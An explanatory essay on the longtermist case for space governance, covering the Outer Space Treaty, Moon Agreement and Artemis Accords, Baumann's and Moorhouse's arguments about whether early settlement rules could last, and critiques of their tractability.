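# The Longtermist Case for Space Governance and the Objections to It

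## What space governance is and how longtermists choose causes

Space governance is the set of laws, norms and institutions that structure activity in space, and the means of enforcing them. It includes, for example, a treaty that bars states from claiming the Moon and the licence that a national regulator gives a satellite company. For most of the subject's history, lawyers, diplomats and military planners have worked on it. In the last few years it has also drawn a small number of longtermists, who hold that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. They argue that people may one day settle large parts of space, and that the rules in force when settlement begins could shape what follows for a very long time. If so, working on those rules now may be among the best ways to improve the far future.

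Tobias Baumann made this case in a forum post in January 2020. Fin Moorhouse followed in February 2022 with *Space governance*, a profile (since revised) for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. William MacAskill and Moorhouse have developed another version since 2025 at Forethought, a research organisation. Critics reply that early rules will not last, that outsiders cannot influence those rules, or that work on artificial intelligence matters more.

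### Two subjects under one name

Most work on space governance deals with problems that already exist. In 2025 the Legal Subcommittee of the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space had debris, traffic management and small satellites on its agenda, because Earth's orbits are already crowded. According to 80,000 Hours, by mid-2025 operators were running about 12,000 satellites, some 10,000 of them in low orbit, and past launches had left around 130 million pieces of debris. Near-term work also covers weapons that can disable satellites and mining on the Moon or asteroids, though nobody mines there commercially yet.

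Baumann calls the rules for large-scale settlement "long-term space governance". They would cover who, if anyone, may own a planet around another star, whether a settlement should begin with a constitution, and whether an uncrewed craft must obey instructions that people on Earth send after it has left. The longtermist case rests mainly on this part of space governance.

Near-term and long-term space governance overlap, since a rule about lunar ore could become the precedent for a rule about whole planets. But a reader can think debris is a serious problem without believing that constitutions for distant settlements would work. Success with near-term rules also doesn't show that anyone can make progress on long-term ones. Countries that operate satellites have a reason to agree on traffic rules because they lose money when satellites collide, but no government has a comparable stake in other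 solar systems.

### The law as it stands

The central document is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. It had 116 parties on 1 January 2025, according to the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space's *Status of International Agreements relating to activities in outer space* (2025). The Dutch Treaty Database's *Treaty on principles governing the activities of States* lists Latvia and Malaysia as joining later that year.

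Article II of the treaty makes outer space and everything in it "not subject to national appropriation" by a claim of sovereignty, by use or occupation, or "by any other means" (United Nations, 2002). A state that lands first and builds a base therefore gains no title to the ground, but it keeps the base. Under Article VIII, the state that registered a spacecraft retains jurisdiction over the craft and its crew, and whoever owned an object before it landed still owns it afterwards.

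States still defend this rule. When Colombia ratified the treaty in March 2024, it declared that a segment of the geostationary orbit, the ring in which satellites keep pace with Earth's rotation, was part of Colombia. By November 2025, ten governments had rejected the declaration, most of them citing Article II. The Dutch Treaty Database lists the United States and Russia among the ten.

In Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty, the parties promise not to place nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, on celestial bodies or anywhere else in space. They also agree not to build military bases, test weapons or carry out military manoeuvres on the Moon and other celestial bodies. Neither promise covers conventional weapons in orbit or missiles fired at satellites from the ground.

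Article I commits the parties to explore and use space "for the benefit and in the interests of all countries". It contains no formula for applying this standard, sets no share for poorer countries, and assigns no one to judge whether a mission meets it.

The treaty is least clear about private ownership of resources. Article II forbids "national" appropriation, a term the drafters left undefined. Article VI requires companies to have the "authorization and continuing supervision" of a state, so companies may clearly operate in space, but it is unclear whether they may keep what they mine. One reading treats ore like fish from the high seas, which belong to the crew that catches them even though nobody owns the sea. On the opposite reading, a state that licenses a company to keep ore has itself appropriated the ore "by any other means", through the company. In the 80,000 Hours profile, Moorhouse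 calls the treaty ambiguous on this point and finds that Article I does little to clarify it.

Two articles of the Outer Space Treaty matter for anyone who hopes that space law will last. A party can leave on one year's notice (Article XVI), and an amendment binds only the states that accept it (Article XV). The treaty also didn't set up a court or a police force, as Space Daily's *The treaty that governs the Moon was written in 1967* (2026) points out.

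Diplomats tried to settle the resource question in the Moon Agreement of 1979. Article 11 declares the Moon and its natural resources "the common heritage of mankind". No state, organisation, company or person may own the surface, what lies beneath it, or resources "in place". The parties also commit to setting up an international regime for exploiting those resources once exploitation is about to become feasible. One purpose of the regime is "equitable sharing" of the benefits. The same terms apply to every other celestial body in the solar system except the Earth, but not to settlements around other stars.

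The UN's register for the *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon* lists 17 parties, and none of the main space powers (the United States, Russia and China) is among them. France and India signed but never ratified. Moorhouse argues that the "common heritage" clause, though vague, too strongly suggested a regime in which those who did the work would have to share all the rewards. The text is milder than that, since it promises "special consideration" to countries that contributed to exploring the Moon as well as to developing countries. Still, ratifying meant agreeing to a regime whose terms nobody had written yet, and the governments most likely to reach the resources had the most to lose if those terms turned out badly.

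Saudi Arabia has since left the Moon Agreement, effective January 2024. In *Four key points regarding Saudi Arabia's withdrawal from the Moon Agreement*, Listner calls the withdrawal "not entirely unexpected" given the country's plans for its space sector and its part in the Artemis Accords, a newer, American-led arrangement.

The United States had already addressed the ownership question in 2015, when Congress passed the Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act, which gives American citizens and companies property rights in the space resources they obtain. Congress added that the country was not claiming sovereignty over any celestial body, in effect adopting the fishing-boat reading of the 1967 treaty. Lawyers still dispute that reading, but Luxembourg and the United Arab Emirates have passed their own space resource laws.

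The Artemis Accords extended the American position to other countries. They are principles for states that want to cooperate in exploring the Moon and beyond, and they accompany NASA's Artemis programme of lunar missions. The first eight states signed on 13 October 2020, according to a Ukrainian government notice, *Portugal became the 60th member of the Artemis Agreement*. Signatories agree to register their space objects, avoid interfering with each other's activities, release scientific data and help in emergencies, according to SpaceRef's *Kingdom Of Saudi Arabia Signs The Artemis Accords*. They also affirm that extracting resources is not in itself national appropriation. The Accords are not binding and do not amend the 1967 treaty, and Space Daily notes that they create no body to enforce them.

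Governments have found the Artemis Accords easy to join. Portugal became the 60th signatory in January 2026 and Vietnam the 78th in October, as Shaw reported in *NASA Welcomes Vietnam as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory* (2026). In about six years, the Accords have gained more than four times as many signatories as the Moon Agreement has members. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, because governments risk little by signing a text nobody can enforce. China and Russia, which have announced a lunar programme with its own rules, also remain outside the Accords.

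A new binding treaty looks unlikely for the moment. In April 2026, the American delegation told the UN's Legal Subcommittee that "the current international legal framework is effective" and that it saw no need for further binding agreements on the fundamental issues, according to the United Nations transcript *Outer Space*. UN officials had taken a different view in the agenda that led to the Summit of the Future in September 2024. 80,000 Hours reports that they described existing arrangements as giving "only general guidance" on permanent settlement and on managing resources. Their description is hard to deny on settlement. Article II of the Outer Space Treaty has no outer boundary, so on its face no state may claim a planet around another star. But neither the treaty nor anything since explains how the people living there should govern themselves, or who should settle their disputes with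 their neighbours.

### Longtermism and the three tests

Gaps in the law alone do not justify a career in space governance, so longtermists add an argument that starts from the size of the future. On their view, people who will live thousands or millions of years from now matter as much as people alive today. There may be vastly more of these future people, and some choices made now could predictably make their lives better or worse. Expanding into space would allow for even more of them. Moorhouse notes in the profile that the Earth will probably become uninhabitable within about a billion years, while stars will be able to support life for at least tens of thousands of times longer.

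The argument depends mostly on the claim about predictable influence, which is much harder to establish than the claim about numbers. Someone can accept that future people matter as much as present people and still doubt that anyone today can do much for those who will live around distant stars.

To decide where to put money and effort, longtermists compare cause areas. A cause area is a problem, or a cluster of related problems, that people choose to work on or fund as a unit. They usually apply three tests, which they borrow from the wider effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Importance is how much is at stake. Tractability is how much progress extra work buys. Neglectedness is how little others are already doing, and it counts in a cause's favour because the first few people on a problem can usually pick off the easiest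 gains. (80,000 Hours calls the same tests scale, solvability and neglectedness.)

With suitable definitions the three multiply together:

good done by one more worker = (value of solving one percentage point of the problem) × (percentage points solved by a 1% increase in work) × (percentage increase in work that one more worker brings)

In a made-up example, completely solving cause A would be worth a million units of good, and completely solving cause B would be worth a thousand. Ten people work on A and a hundred work on B.

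| | Cause A | Cause B |
|---|---|---|
| Importance: value of one percentage point | 10,000 | 10 |
| Tractability: points solved by 1% more work | 0.00001 | 0.5 |
| Neglectedness: increase from one more worker | 10% | 1% |
| Good done by one more worker | 1 | 5 |

Cause A can have a thousand times the stakes of cause B and a tenth of the workers, yet an extra worker can do five times as much good on B. This happens when extra work makes far less progress on A. If it makes no progress at all, it does no good, however large the stakes.

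The example also shows how sensitive these calculations can be to the tractability estimate. If A's tractability were 0.0001 instead of 0.00001, the extra worker there would do 10 units of good, twice as much as on B. Both figures are tiny, and it is hard to imagine evidence that would show which is right. Long-term space governance has the same problem. Hardly anyone denies that a great deal would be at stake if people settled the galaxy, so the disagreement is mostly about tractability.

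Three more terms come up often in that debate. The first is washout, the loss of an early action's effects because later events override them. In the calculation above, washout counts as low tractability, because a founding rule that settlers later discard solves none of the problem, however wise it was.

Lock-in happens when values, rules or a distribution of power become very hard to change for a very long time. Both good and bad rules can be locked in, which is why some people want to act early and others want to wait.

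Transformative AI is AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. By automating the engineering, it could allow large-scale space settlement much sooner, but it could also undo any rules people had agreed on beforehand.

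## Baumann's 2020 argument and whether early rules would last

In *Space governance is important, tractable and neglected*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 7 January 2020, Baumann (2020) argued that longtermists had overlooked space governance and should give it some of their attention. This was a modest claim, since Baumann thought that only a few people should make a career of the subject and that it need not matter more than work on AI.

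### The five premises

The argument depends on five premises:

1. Large-scale settlement would have astronomical stakes. The Milky Way alone contains at least 100 billion planets.
2. Settlement could go extremely well or extremely badly, depending partly on the rules.
3. Early rules may last, or may shape the rules that replace them.
4. Few powerful groups have a stake in long-term rules yet, so a small effort could have a large effect.
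5. Almost nobody is working on long-term rules.

Baumann's second premise is that some ways of settling the galaxy would be far better than others. If they were all about equally good, it would hardly matter which rules the settlers followed, however large space is. In the best outcomes, settlers with different values compromise, and they have so much matter and energy to share that almost everyone does very well. In the worst, they go to war across many star systems and cause suffering on an astronomical scale. Baumann worries most about risks of suffering on that scale, which are called s-risks.

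The fourth premise is political. The main spacefaring powers often have competing interests, which may be why space law has advanced so little. But they compete mostly over near-term matters and are still indifferent to distant colonies, so advocates of long-term rules might make progress without taking sides in existing disputes. Baumann admits that this indifference could also make governments uninterested in discussing the subject, and says he does not have a good sense of how tractable the work is.

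In 2020 the fifth premise was easy to defend, since Baumann knew of nobody doing systematic work on long-term rules. A few people have since tried to do such work. According to a later forum post, *Space governance is not a cause area*, the subject was briefly fashionable, and enthusiasts founded the Space Futures Initiative and the Center for Space Governance. Then the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which had funded the Space Futures Initiative, collapsed, and many of the people involved moved to AI safety or s-risks. The field is probably still neglected, but this is less encouraging than if nobody had noticed it, because the people who left may have found little they could do.

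There is also no agreed set of rules to promote. One commenter on Baumann's post suspected that space governance lacked advocacy rather than research. Another replied that nobody yet knew which rules would be good by longtermist standards, so there was nothing specific to advocate. Baumann also puts research first.

### Enforcement over interstellar distances

The post's most distinctive argument is that the rules might have to be set before the settlers leave. The nearest star beyond the Sun is about 4.3 light years away. If settlers there broke an agreement, the news would take 4.3 years to reach Earth and a reply would take just as long, so they would hear nothing back for at least 8.6 years. A ship sent in response at a tenth of the speed of light would arrive about 47 years after the breach. Earth could not enforce an agreement at all in a galaxy 2.5 million light years away.

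On Earth, the threat of punishment deters people partly because punishment can arrive before they have gained much from the offence. Settlers around another star would have decades to complete an offence and arm themselves before any punishment arrived. Baumann therefore suggests that agreements may hold only if each colony has its own means of surveillance and enforcement from the outset, so that nobody needs to send orders across light years. For example, a colony could have monitoring equipment that the settlers cannot switch off, or factories that cannot make certain weapons.

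If that is right, people must agree on the rules before the first ships leave. Once independent colonies exist without such mechanisms, no later treaty can force the colonies to adopt them. Baumann gives the same reason for not leaving the question to wiser successors, who may arrive too late.

The argument implies a deadline for writing the rules, but it doesn't show that the work should start now. Baumann says only that settlement might begin "within the next centuries". If the first ships leave in 300 years, people living 250 years from now could write the rules, and they would know far more about the ships. It is also unclear whether a built-in mechanism would survive if people lived beside it for generations and had the tools to take it apart. Baumann lists the feasibility of enforcement among the questions for further research.

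Baumann also sees a nearer-term reason to act, because he thinks today's ambiguous space law could start a race to claim resources and end in serious conflict. Clearer rules might then reduce the risk of a war between great powers, even if no one ever left the solar system.

### Limits on ownership

If settlers have to take enforcement with them, someone must decide beforehand what to enforce. The simplest arrangement would divide space among owners and let each do as they liked with their share. Baumann thinks this may well emerge by default and would arguably suit commercial and selfish interests.

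The objection to it is that the victims of an s-risk may own nothing. An owner could create vast numbers of animals or digital minds and make them suffer, and under unrestricted property rights no outsider would be entitled to stop it. Baumann offers three alternatives as first ideas:

- Owners keep their property, but a sufficient number of other actors can veto a use they consider malicious.
- Nobody owns territory. A central authority licenses particular uses of particular resources, much as a local council grants planning permission.
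- Many stakeholders hold space as a commons and control it together, democratically.

The veto, licensing and shared control all assume that someone can enforce them. The veto interferes least with owners, but outsiders have to learn of the malicious use in time, which is unlikely if the news takes years to arrive. Licensing can settle more before departure, so it fits the enforcement argument better. But it also creates an authority whose errors and abuses would be as hard to undo as anything else built into a colony. Shared control would work badly for decisions that could not wait 8.6 years for an exchange of views.

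### Washout and the survival of rules

The third premise drew the sharpest criticism. A commenter expected later and more powerful forces to undo any early work, and compared space with the American frontier. The United States often made treaties with native peoples and lived beside them fairly peacefully, until they had resources that settlers or the government badly wanted. Then the stronger side fabricated treaty violations or used force. The commenter also offered the laws of war as a counterexample. States sometimes break these laws, but they often respect them at least nominally and make some effort to punish offenders who are not too powerful to reach.

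In the frontier cases, the treaties failed once the land had become valuable and one side had grown much stronger. Large-scale settlement of space could easily bring both changes at once.

Baumann had anticipated the worry in the post, replying that it is at least plausible that laws and ways of governing last a long time, or that the final outcome depends on having good ones early. Existing laws might also set a precedent for later ones. Baumann gave much the same answer about AI, and also said that similar objections apply to many other attempts to improve the long-term future. That is a fair reply to other longtermists, but a sceptic can accept it and conclude that all those attempts are doubtful.

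A calculation with invented numbers shows how durable early rules must be for the argument to work. Suppose a rule has an 80% chance of surviving each decade, whatever happened in earlier decades. Its chance of lasting 30 years is 0.8³, or about 51%, and its chance of lasting 100 years is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

| Chance of surviving each decade | Lasts 30 years | Lasts 100 years | Lasts 300 years |
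|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 51% | 11% | 0.1% |
| 95% | 86% | 60% | 21% |
| 99% | 97% | 90% | 74% |

Even a fairly fragile rule has a reasonable chance of still being in force if settlement begins in 30 years, but only a very robust one does if settlement begins in 300 years.

The model assumes the same risk in every decade, which is probably wrong. Rules can become harder to change as people build institutions around them. They can also look secure as long as nobody wants to do what they forbid. The Outer Space Treaty has lasted 59 years, and a rule with an 80% chance of surviving each decade would last that long only about a quarter of the time. But for most of those years no state could have taken over a celestial body anyway, so the treaty's ban on doing so has hardly been tested. Sandler (2025) points out in *Governing Outer Space* that only three states had launched satellites when diplomats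 designed the main space treaties.

Old rules also survive when nobody can agree on new ones. Tepper (2022), in *The Big Bang of Space Governance*, finds that space rule-making has largely stagnated since the mid-1970s because the main institutions have lost much of their capacity to make rules. This stagnation helps those who got their rules adopted early, but it hinders anyone who wants to add a rule about settlement now.

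The model also simplifies by treating a replaced rule as a total loss, although its successor may copy much of it. Even a proposal that no government adopts could matter later. One commenter on Baumann's post imagined leaders suddenly needing rules for space and adopting whatever proposal had already survived a long debate. Conversely, the model overstates the value of a rule that survives on paper but that nobody obeys.

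It also ignores what would have happened without the early work. The philosopher Christian Tarsney includes this in a more careful model of washout. *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (Tarsney 2023) compares spending a million dollars on preventing human extinction with spending it on public health in poor countries. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper, the longtermist project is vulnerable to two types of "exogenous nullifying events". Some destroy the gain, while others would have produced the same gain anyway and so make the early work redundant. Later generations writing the same good rule for themselves would be an example of the second type.

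Tarsney calculates that, if people spread through space, the longtermist project has the higher expected value as long as nullifying events occur at a rate below about 0.000135 a year, or roughly one in 7,400 years. The rule with an 80% chance of surviving each decade fails at a rate of about one in 45 years. The threshold would differ for a space treaty, and Tarsney only counts nullifying events from a thousand years from now, but such a large gap suggests that a treaty would have to last much longer than political rules ordinarily do.

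Built-in enforcement could help the rule last, because the rule would have to survive ordinary politics only until the ships left, and distance would protect it afterwards. This is the best reply available to Baumann, though the mechanism may not work. Another commenter described how it could fail. Early colonies would depend on Earth for supplies, as the International Space Station does, so Earth could control them. Later colonies would be too far away for Earth to help or coerce them much, and would probably govern themselves as they chose. Influence over the early colonies might therefore have little effect on the later ones.

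Even a very stable arrangement is unlikely to last over the longest timescales. In *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, Schwitzgebel supposes that humanity locks in good values, with only a 1% risk of losing them in each million years. The chance that they last a billion years is then about 0.004%. Schwitzgebel concludes that nobody should base decisions on effects a billion years away, but is willing to consider effects over a thousand years. Baumann's argument could still hold on that shorter timescale, but without most of the astronomical stakes, since settling even our own galaxy would take far longer than a thousand years.

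### Why settlement may not come soon

Baumann soon grew more doubtful that large-scale settlement was near. *Thoughts on space colonisation* (Baumann, May 2020) separates the ability to settle space from the willingness to do it. Europeans settled the Americas because the voyage was affordable and the land was about as hospitable as home. Even so, settlement was slow and some colonies failed. Antarctica costs about as much to reach, but people have built only a few research stations there because it is unpleasant to live in. Baumann thinks space resembles Antarctica and is if anything worse, since it lacks even breathable air and normal gravity. Humanity is not short of land either, as there is unused land within 30 miles of central London.

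An article in The Space Review gives one reason to resist the comparison with Antarctica: a colony on another planet might protect humanity from a global catastrophe, whereas one in Antarctica would do almost nothing. That is a reason to want one or two self-sufficient colonies, but it hardly explains why anyone would pay to fill the galaxy.

Baumann allows for exceptions. Advanced AI might make other planets habitable cheaply, or AI systems might themselves seek the matter and energy in space. People might come to value creating as many beings as possible, or competition might reward whoever multiplied fastest, until land did run short.

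These doubts weaken the January argument by making the astronomical stakes less likely to materialise and by lengthening the time a rule must survive. In the table above, a rule with a 95% chance of surviving each decade has an 86% chance of lasting until settlement if settlement is 30 years away, but only 21% if it is 300 years away. The exceptions are also a problem, because settlers under strong pressure to expand would have the strongest motive to discard any rule that slowed them down.

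Settlement may be a poor indicator of s-risks, though. Baumann argues that the technological capacity to create large amounts of suffering is what matters, and does not count mining, exploration or small colonies as s-risks. People who never left Earth could use resources from space to create sentient beings. On that view, rules about how matter and energy may be used are more important than rules about who may live where.

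### Whether to expand at all

Some writers who prioritise preventing suffering would rather delay space expansion than write rules for it. Phil Torres argued in 2018 that settlement could lead to catastrophic wars and concluded "the longer the delay, the better" (reported in Philosophical Disquisitions, *Thomas Hobbes in Space*, 2018). Cirkovic (2018), in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, called this picture largely flawed and warned that such scepticism could delay or prevent a flourishing future.

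In *The Case Against The Stars*, Peppiatt (2026) argues more narrowly that people should not take a step now if it is effectively irreversible, carries a non-negligible risk of catastrophe, has no reliable safeguards yet, and could wait without the loss of comparable benefits. Peppiatt applies this to independent colonies that could expand further, probes that carry microbes to other stars, and self-replicating probes, which would build copies of themselves from material they found. Peppiatt treats settlement within the solar system differently, because he thinks people may be able to govern it more reliably.

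The condition about waiting is the easiest to dispute, since a civilisation that waits might destroy itself first. A ban on departure would also be highly vulnerable to washout, because a single launch could defeat it. If ten actors could launch and each independently had a 95% chance of not doing so for a century, the chance that none of them launched would be about 60%.

In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik (2011) instead proposes a bargain in which people who want to reduce suffering let others colonise space in exchange for stronger safeguards. Tomasik expects colonisation to increase total suffering, but favours compromise because many other people care a great deal about expanding into space.

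## Moorhouse's 2022 profile and the doubts about tractability

Baumann argued that early rules might last, but he gave few details of how settlement would unfold. Fin Moorhouse described two scenarios in the profile that 80,000 Hours published on 14 February 2022. In the first, people settle space gradually, over a century or longer, and a founding document keeps its influence as the settlements grow. In the second, self-replicating probes carry their senders' values to much of the reachable universe and settle it after a short burst of launches.

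### Founding documents

Moorhouse uses the US Constitution as a model for gradual settlement. It has stayed in force while the country's population grew more than 100-fold, and Moorhouse thinks it has fairly steadily reinforced democracy and free speech. A founding document for the first settlements, or a substantial extension of the Outer Space Treaty, might have a similar effect.

Moorhouse qualifies the comparison in a note, saying that constitutions rarely last nearly as long as the American one, so readers should start off "very sceptical" that a space constitution written today would survive long enough to matter. The American case is also favourable because the constitution was written for a country that already existed, with citizens who could ratify it and courts that could soon apply it, whereas Mars has no inhabitants to ratify one.

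A document can also survive while its contents change. The original US Constitution protected slavery, which Americans abolished nationwide only in 1865, after a civil war. This supports Moorhouse's claim that founding rules can matter for generations, but it also counts against writing them early.

### Self-replicating probes

In the faster scenario, people launch small probes at very high speed. Each probe carries blueprints and uses material at its destination to build a settlement and more probes. Biological humans would stay behind, though the probes might carry what they needed to run or recreate human minds digitally. Moorhouse thinks this scenario is most likely if advanced AI greatly speeds up technological progress, and lists its plausibility as a research question.

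The first launches could matter so much because self-copying probes could multiply quickly while mostly keeping their original instructions. If the number of probes doubles with each generation, a single probe has more than 100 billion descendants after 37 generations, enough for every planet in Baumann's minimum estimate for the Milky Way. If copying corrupts the senders' instructions 1% of the time, about 69% of the probes in the 37th generation would still carry the original version.

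Copying could therefore preserve instructions much better than politics preserves treaties. But the minds living in a settlement might reinterpret or ignore even accurately copied instructions, unless the probe also built something to enforce them.

Moorhouse quotes Holden Karnofsky, then chief executive of the funder Open Philanthropy, who thought that whoever ran the expansion might choose who governed the settlements and what values they held, "in a way that is stable for many billions of years". Both writers present this only as a possibility, and Moorhouse calls the whole case very speculative. Moorhouse also discloses that Open Philanthropy was a major donor to both 80,000 Hours and the Future of Humanity Institute, where Moorhouse then worked.

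### Sending new instructions

To guard against this kind of lock-in, Moorhouse suggests that countries could agree that every uncrewed mission must be able to respond to messages from Earth after launch. People could then tell a settlement to change course if they later reached a global consensus that it should.

Radio signals travel faster than any spacecraft, but they fade with distance, as Moorhouse notes, and the probe's head start also matters. People on Earth might send a probe to a star 100 light years away and change their minds ten years after launch. If the probe travels at half the speed of light, new instructions reach it 20 years after launch, long before it arrives. If it travels at 99% of the speed of light, they reach the star about nine years after the probe does. By then the probe may already have launched copies of itself, and the instructions would have to reach those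 as well.

The rule would also give great power to whoever controlled the transmitter. A government that seized it could redirect settlements otherwise beyond its reach, so people would have to agree on whose instructions counted.

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) describes a much stronger version of the idea. Every probe would carry a superintelligent AI that could overpower the colony if necessary. The AI would stop the colonists from seizing their neighbours' resources, endangering the rest of the universe or creating astronomical suffering, and it would let no further probe leave without a copy of itself. Legitimate authorities could update its rules. The proposal combines Baumann's on-the-spot enforcement with Moorhouse's wish to keep decisions open. The paper acknowledges that adopting such a system would itself be a lock-in event and that a flaw common to all the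 enforcers could endanger every colony. It leans towards opposing the system without strong guarantees that the AI would enforce only a narrow code.

### The risk of acting too early

People have very little idea what kind of future in space would be best, so Moorhouse favours a period of reflection before any expansion that would be hard to reverse. He cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that waiting would sacrifice relatively little, because galaxies last for billions of years and any delay we could realistically cause would last years or decades. On that argument, a small reduction in the risk of settlement going badly matters more than an earlier start.

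The same reasoning can count against writing rules now. If later generations will understand the subject better and have similar opportunities to act, today's advocates might only lock in something worse. Moorhouse accepts this as an objection to careers spent passing or promoting space law. It applies much less to exploratory research, unless people mistake tentative ideas for confident recommendations. Doing nothing also has risks, because without rules the most expansionist groups might dominate, and nobody could easily undo the result.

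This objection gets weaker as the washout objection gets stronger. If present rules are almost certain to wash out, bad ones will do little lasting harm. But if rules can last, so can their mistakes, and evidence that a rule would endure is also evidence that getting it wrong would do more harm. A duty to keep probes responsive holds up fairly well against this objection because it leaves later people with a choice, while a detailed scheme for dividing up other solar systems does badly.

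Some people want to settle space to escape overbearing government. Moorhouse replies that governance can include voluntary coalitions, and that preventing overreach would count as useful work. All of the most prosperous societies on Earth have relied on binding rules, so anyone who favours anarchy in space should be very confident in it before people leave.

### Who made which claim

Because later writers repeat these ideas, it is easy to credit them to the wrong author.

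| Claim | Source |
|---|---|
| Colonies may need enforcement built in before departure | Baumann |
| Preventing s-risks is the main concern | Baumann |
| Premature lock-in is a danger to plan against | Moorhouse, for 80,000 Hours |
| Self-replicating probes could settle space very quickly | Moorhouse, for 80,000 Hours |
| Probes should be able to respond to messages from Earth | Moorhouse, for 80,000 Hours |
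| Settlements' values might stay stable for "many billions of years" | Karnofsky, whom Moorhouse quotes |
| Every probe should carry an AI enforcer with updatable rules | Forethought |

The profile has also changed since 2022. Moorhouse posted a shortened version on the Effective Altruism Forum on 8 May 2022, which already contained both settlement scenarios, Karnofsky's line, the worry about premature lock-in and a question about what rules should cover instructions sent to spacecraft that have left Earth. The full proposal about responsive probes appears only in the longer profile, but Moorhouse marked a cut at that point in the forum version, so the proposal may also date from 2022.

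Several other revisions make the profile more cautious about treaties. In May 2022, Moorhouse wrote that the major agreements under discussion stood "some chance of being adopted within a decade", and hoped that a major new space treaty might follow. The current profile omits that estimate and replaces the hoped-for treaty with "agreements and cooperation".

### Blinded satellites and the risk of war

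Moorhouse also gives a reason to work on space governance that applies even if no one settles other planets. Armed forces use satellites to spot missile launches, nuclear explosions and troop movements. A government that lost those satellites would be much less sure whether it was under attack, and might respond to a false alarm or a minor provocation as if a war had begun. India, China, the United States and Russia are all developing weapons that can disable satellites, and some have tested them. Satellites are hard to repair and usually expensive to replace.

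Moorhouse illustrates the danger of missing information with an incident from the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. An American warship dropped depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. The submarine was too deep to monitor radio traffic, and its captain, thinking that war might have broken out, ordered the crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo. The flotilla's commander, who happened to be on board, vetoed the order. Satellites played no part, so the story supports only the general point that people who cannot see what is happening may assume the worst.

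Moorhouse suggests agreements to restrict attacks on reconnaissance satellites, preferably made before anyone has built or tested the weapons concerned. As evidence that disarmament agreements can work, Moorhouse cites the START and New START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear arsenals. However, such agreements do not necessarily last. New START's terms did not allow it to run past February 2026.

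A treaty that prevented a nuclear war in the 2030s would have succeeded even if governments abandoned it in the 2040s, so the objection that early agreements will wash out is much weaker here. But arms control in space has to compete with every other way of preventing war between great powers, and Moorhouse does not estimate how much of the risk of such a war comes from satellites.

### Whether outsiders can change the rules

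Moorhouse expects space governance to be hard to influence. Powerful countries and companies lead the negotiations, and a diplomat who reached the right UN committee might find that political forces had already determined the outcome. Individuals do sometimes succeed. In 1958, the Soviet deputy health minister Viktor Zhdanov proposed eradicating smallpox worldwide and persuaded other governments to try, and by 1977 they had done it. But smallpox was killing people at the time and an effective vaccine already existed, whereas someone promoting rules for other solar systems can't offer governments such an immediate benefit.

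Moorhouse argues that this lack of immediate interest makes space governance more tractable. Any one state is less likely than humanity to survive to a given date, so it has less reason to care about benefits in the distant future. Suppose a state has a 50% chance of surviving each century and humanity has a 95% chance. The state then has about a 3% chance of surviving 500 years, compared with 77% for humanity. Its diplomats lose very little by conceding a point that matters only that far in the future, and they can use the concession to show goodwill to other countries.

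Baumann had also hoped that governments' indifference would make agreement easier, and Moorhouse adds a reason why it might. But giving up something of little present value is weak evidence of commitment, and the governments in power when settlement begins will have much more at stake than the ones that signed. Diplomats may also refuse a rule about distant planets because it could set a precedent for the Moon. When negotiators finished the Moon Agreement in 1979, lunar mining was decades away at best, yet none of the main space powers joined. Moorhouse admits that it is "not obvious" that the argument holds in practice, and treats the durability of such agreements as a separate question.

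Several people with experience of the space sector doubted the methods. Jackson Wagner, an engineer at the satellite navigation company Xona Space Systems, replied to the May 2022 version that Moorhouse had put too much weight on the UN and too little on American policy. By Wagner's count, the 19 countries that had signed the Artemis Accords by then accounted for 1,601 of the 1,807 objects launched into space in 2021, or about 89%. American regulations are also more detailed and forceful than broad international agreements. For example, the Federal Communications Commission licenses satellite constellations and regulates debris, and the Federal Aviation Administration licenses launches and re-entries.

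Wagner also thought that SpaceX was well placed to dominate any early settlement of the Moon or Mars. Nobody was likely to talk the company out of going to Mars, but outsiders might influence its ideas about how to govern a city there.

This advice suits gradual settlement, in which the leading country or company might set the pattern for those that follow. It works less well for self-replicating probes, because one launch from anywhere could defeat the rules. Wagner recognised the difference and thought universal treaties best for dangers that can be prevented only if everyone complies, including a reckless probe launch. The probe scenario has the highest stakes, and it needs a universal treaty, which is the hardest kind of agreement to get.

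Ezell (2022), in *Influencing United Nations Space Governance*, was more hopeful about the UN and saw the Secretary-General's new agenda as a chance to act on the tractable issues. One was debris, which could set off a chain of collisions and make some orbits unusable. Ezell rated work on it as important and tractable but not very neglected. The UN may therefore be most useful on problems that many people already work on. In April 2026 the American delegation rejected further binding agreements, which supports Wagner's view on fundamental rules, at least for now.

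Another reply to the May 2022 version came from a researcher at the charity adviser Founders Pledge, almost certainly Christian Ruhl. The commenter had recently worked on space policy at a think tank, which fits the career that Founders Pledge's *Christian Ruhl* describes. The commenter agreed that the field was very neglected but doubted that formal arms control would work, because the great powers were unlikely to agree to anything so sensitive and cheating would be easy when the same technology can serve peaceful and military purposes. For instance, a spacecraft that can grab debris might also be able to grab an enemy satellite.

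Ruhl preferred norms, industry standards and confidence-building measures, which governments had already tried in cybersecurity. Some evidence from space supports this approach. According to 80,000 Hours, UN working groups on responsible behaviour led several countries to promise not to test anti-satellite missiles, while proposals for a binding treaty have made no progress. The current profile also says that disarmament agreements could be non-binding. Norms don't require a treaty, but they don't solve the verification problem, since a government can keep a promise not to test missiles while continuing to build them.

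In February 2025, a commenter called David T argued more bluntly, in the discussion under *Space governance is not a cause area*, that tractability was a bigger problem than neglect. David T expected to be among the few people directing commercial research grants towards work that might count as space governance. Everyone in the sector already knows that anti-satellite weapons are a terrible idea, but governments test them anyway because nobody can make them stop. Similarly, SpaceX's American licence already requires it to deorbit its satellites at the end of their lives, and if the company ever ignored that duty, a shortage of research would not be the cause.

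David T was wrong to add that anti-satellite weapons have "technically" been illegal since 1966, because the Outer Space Treaty does not cover missiles fired from the ground. The general point still holds, and it is strongest for well-understood problems such as debris and weapons tests. It applies less to settlement, where more research could still help.

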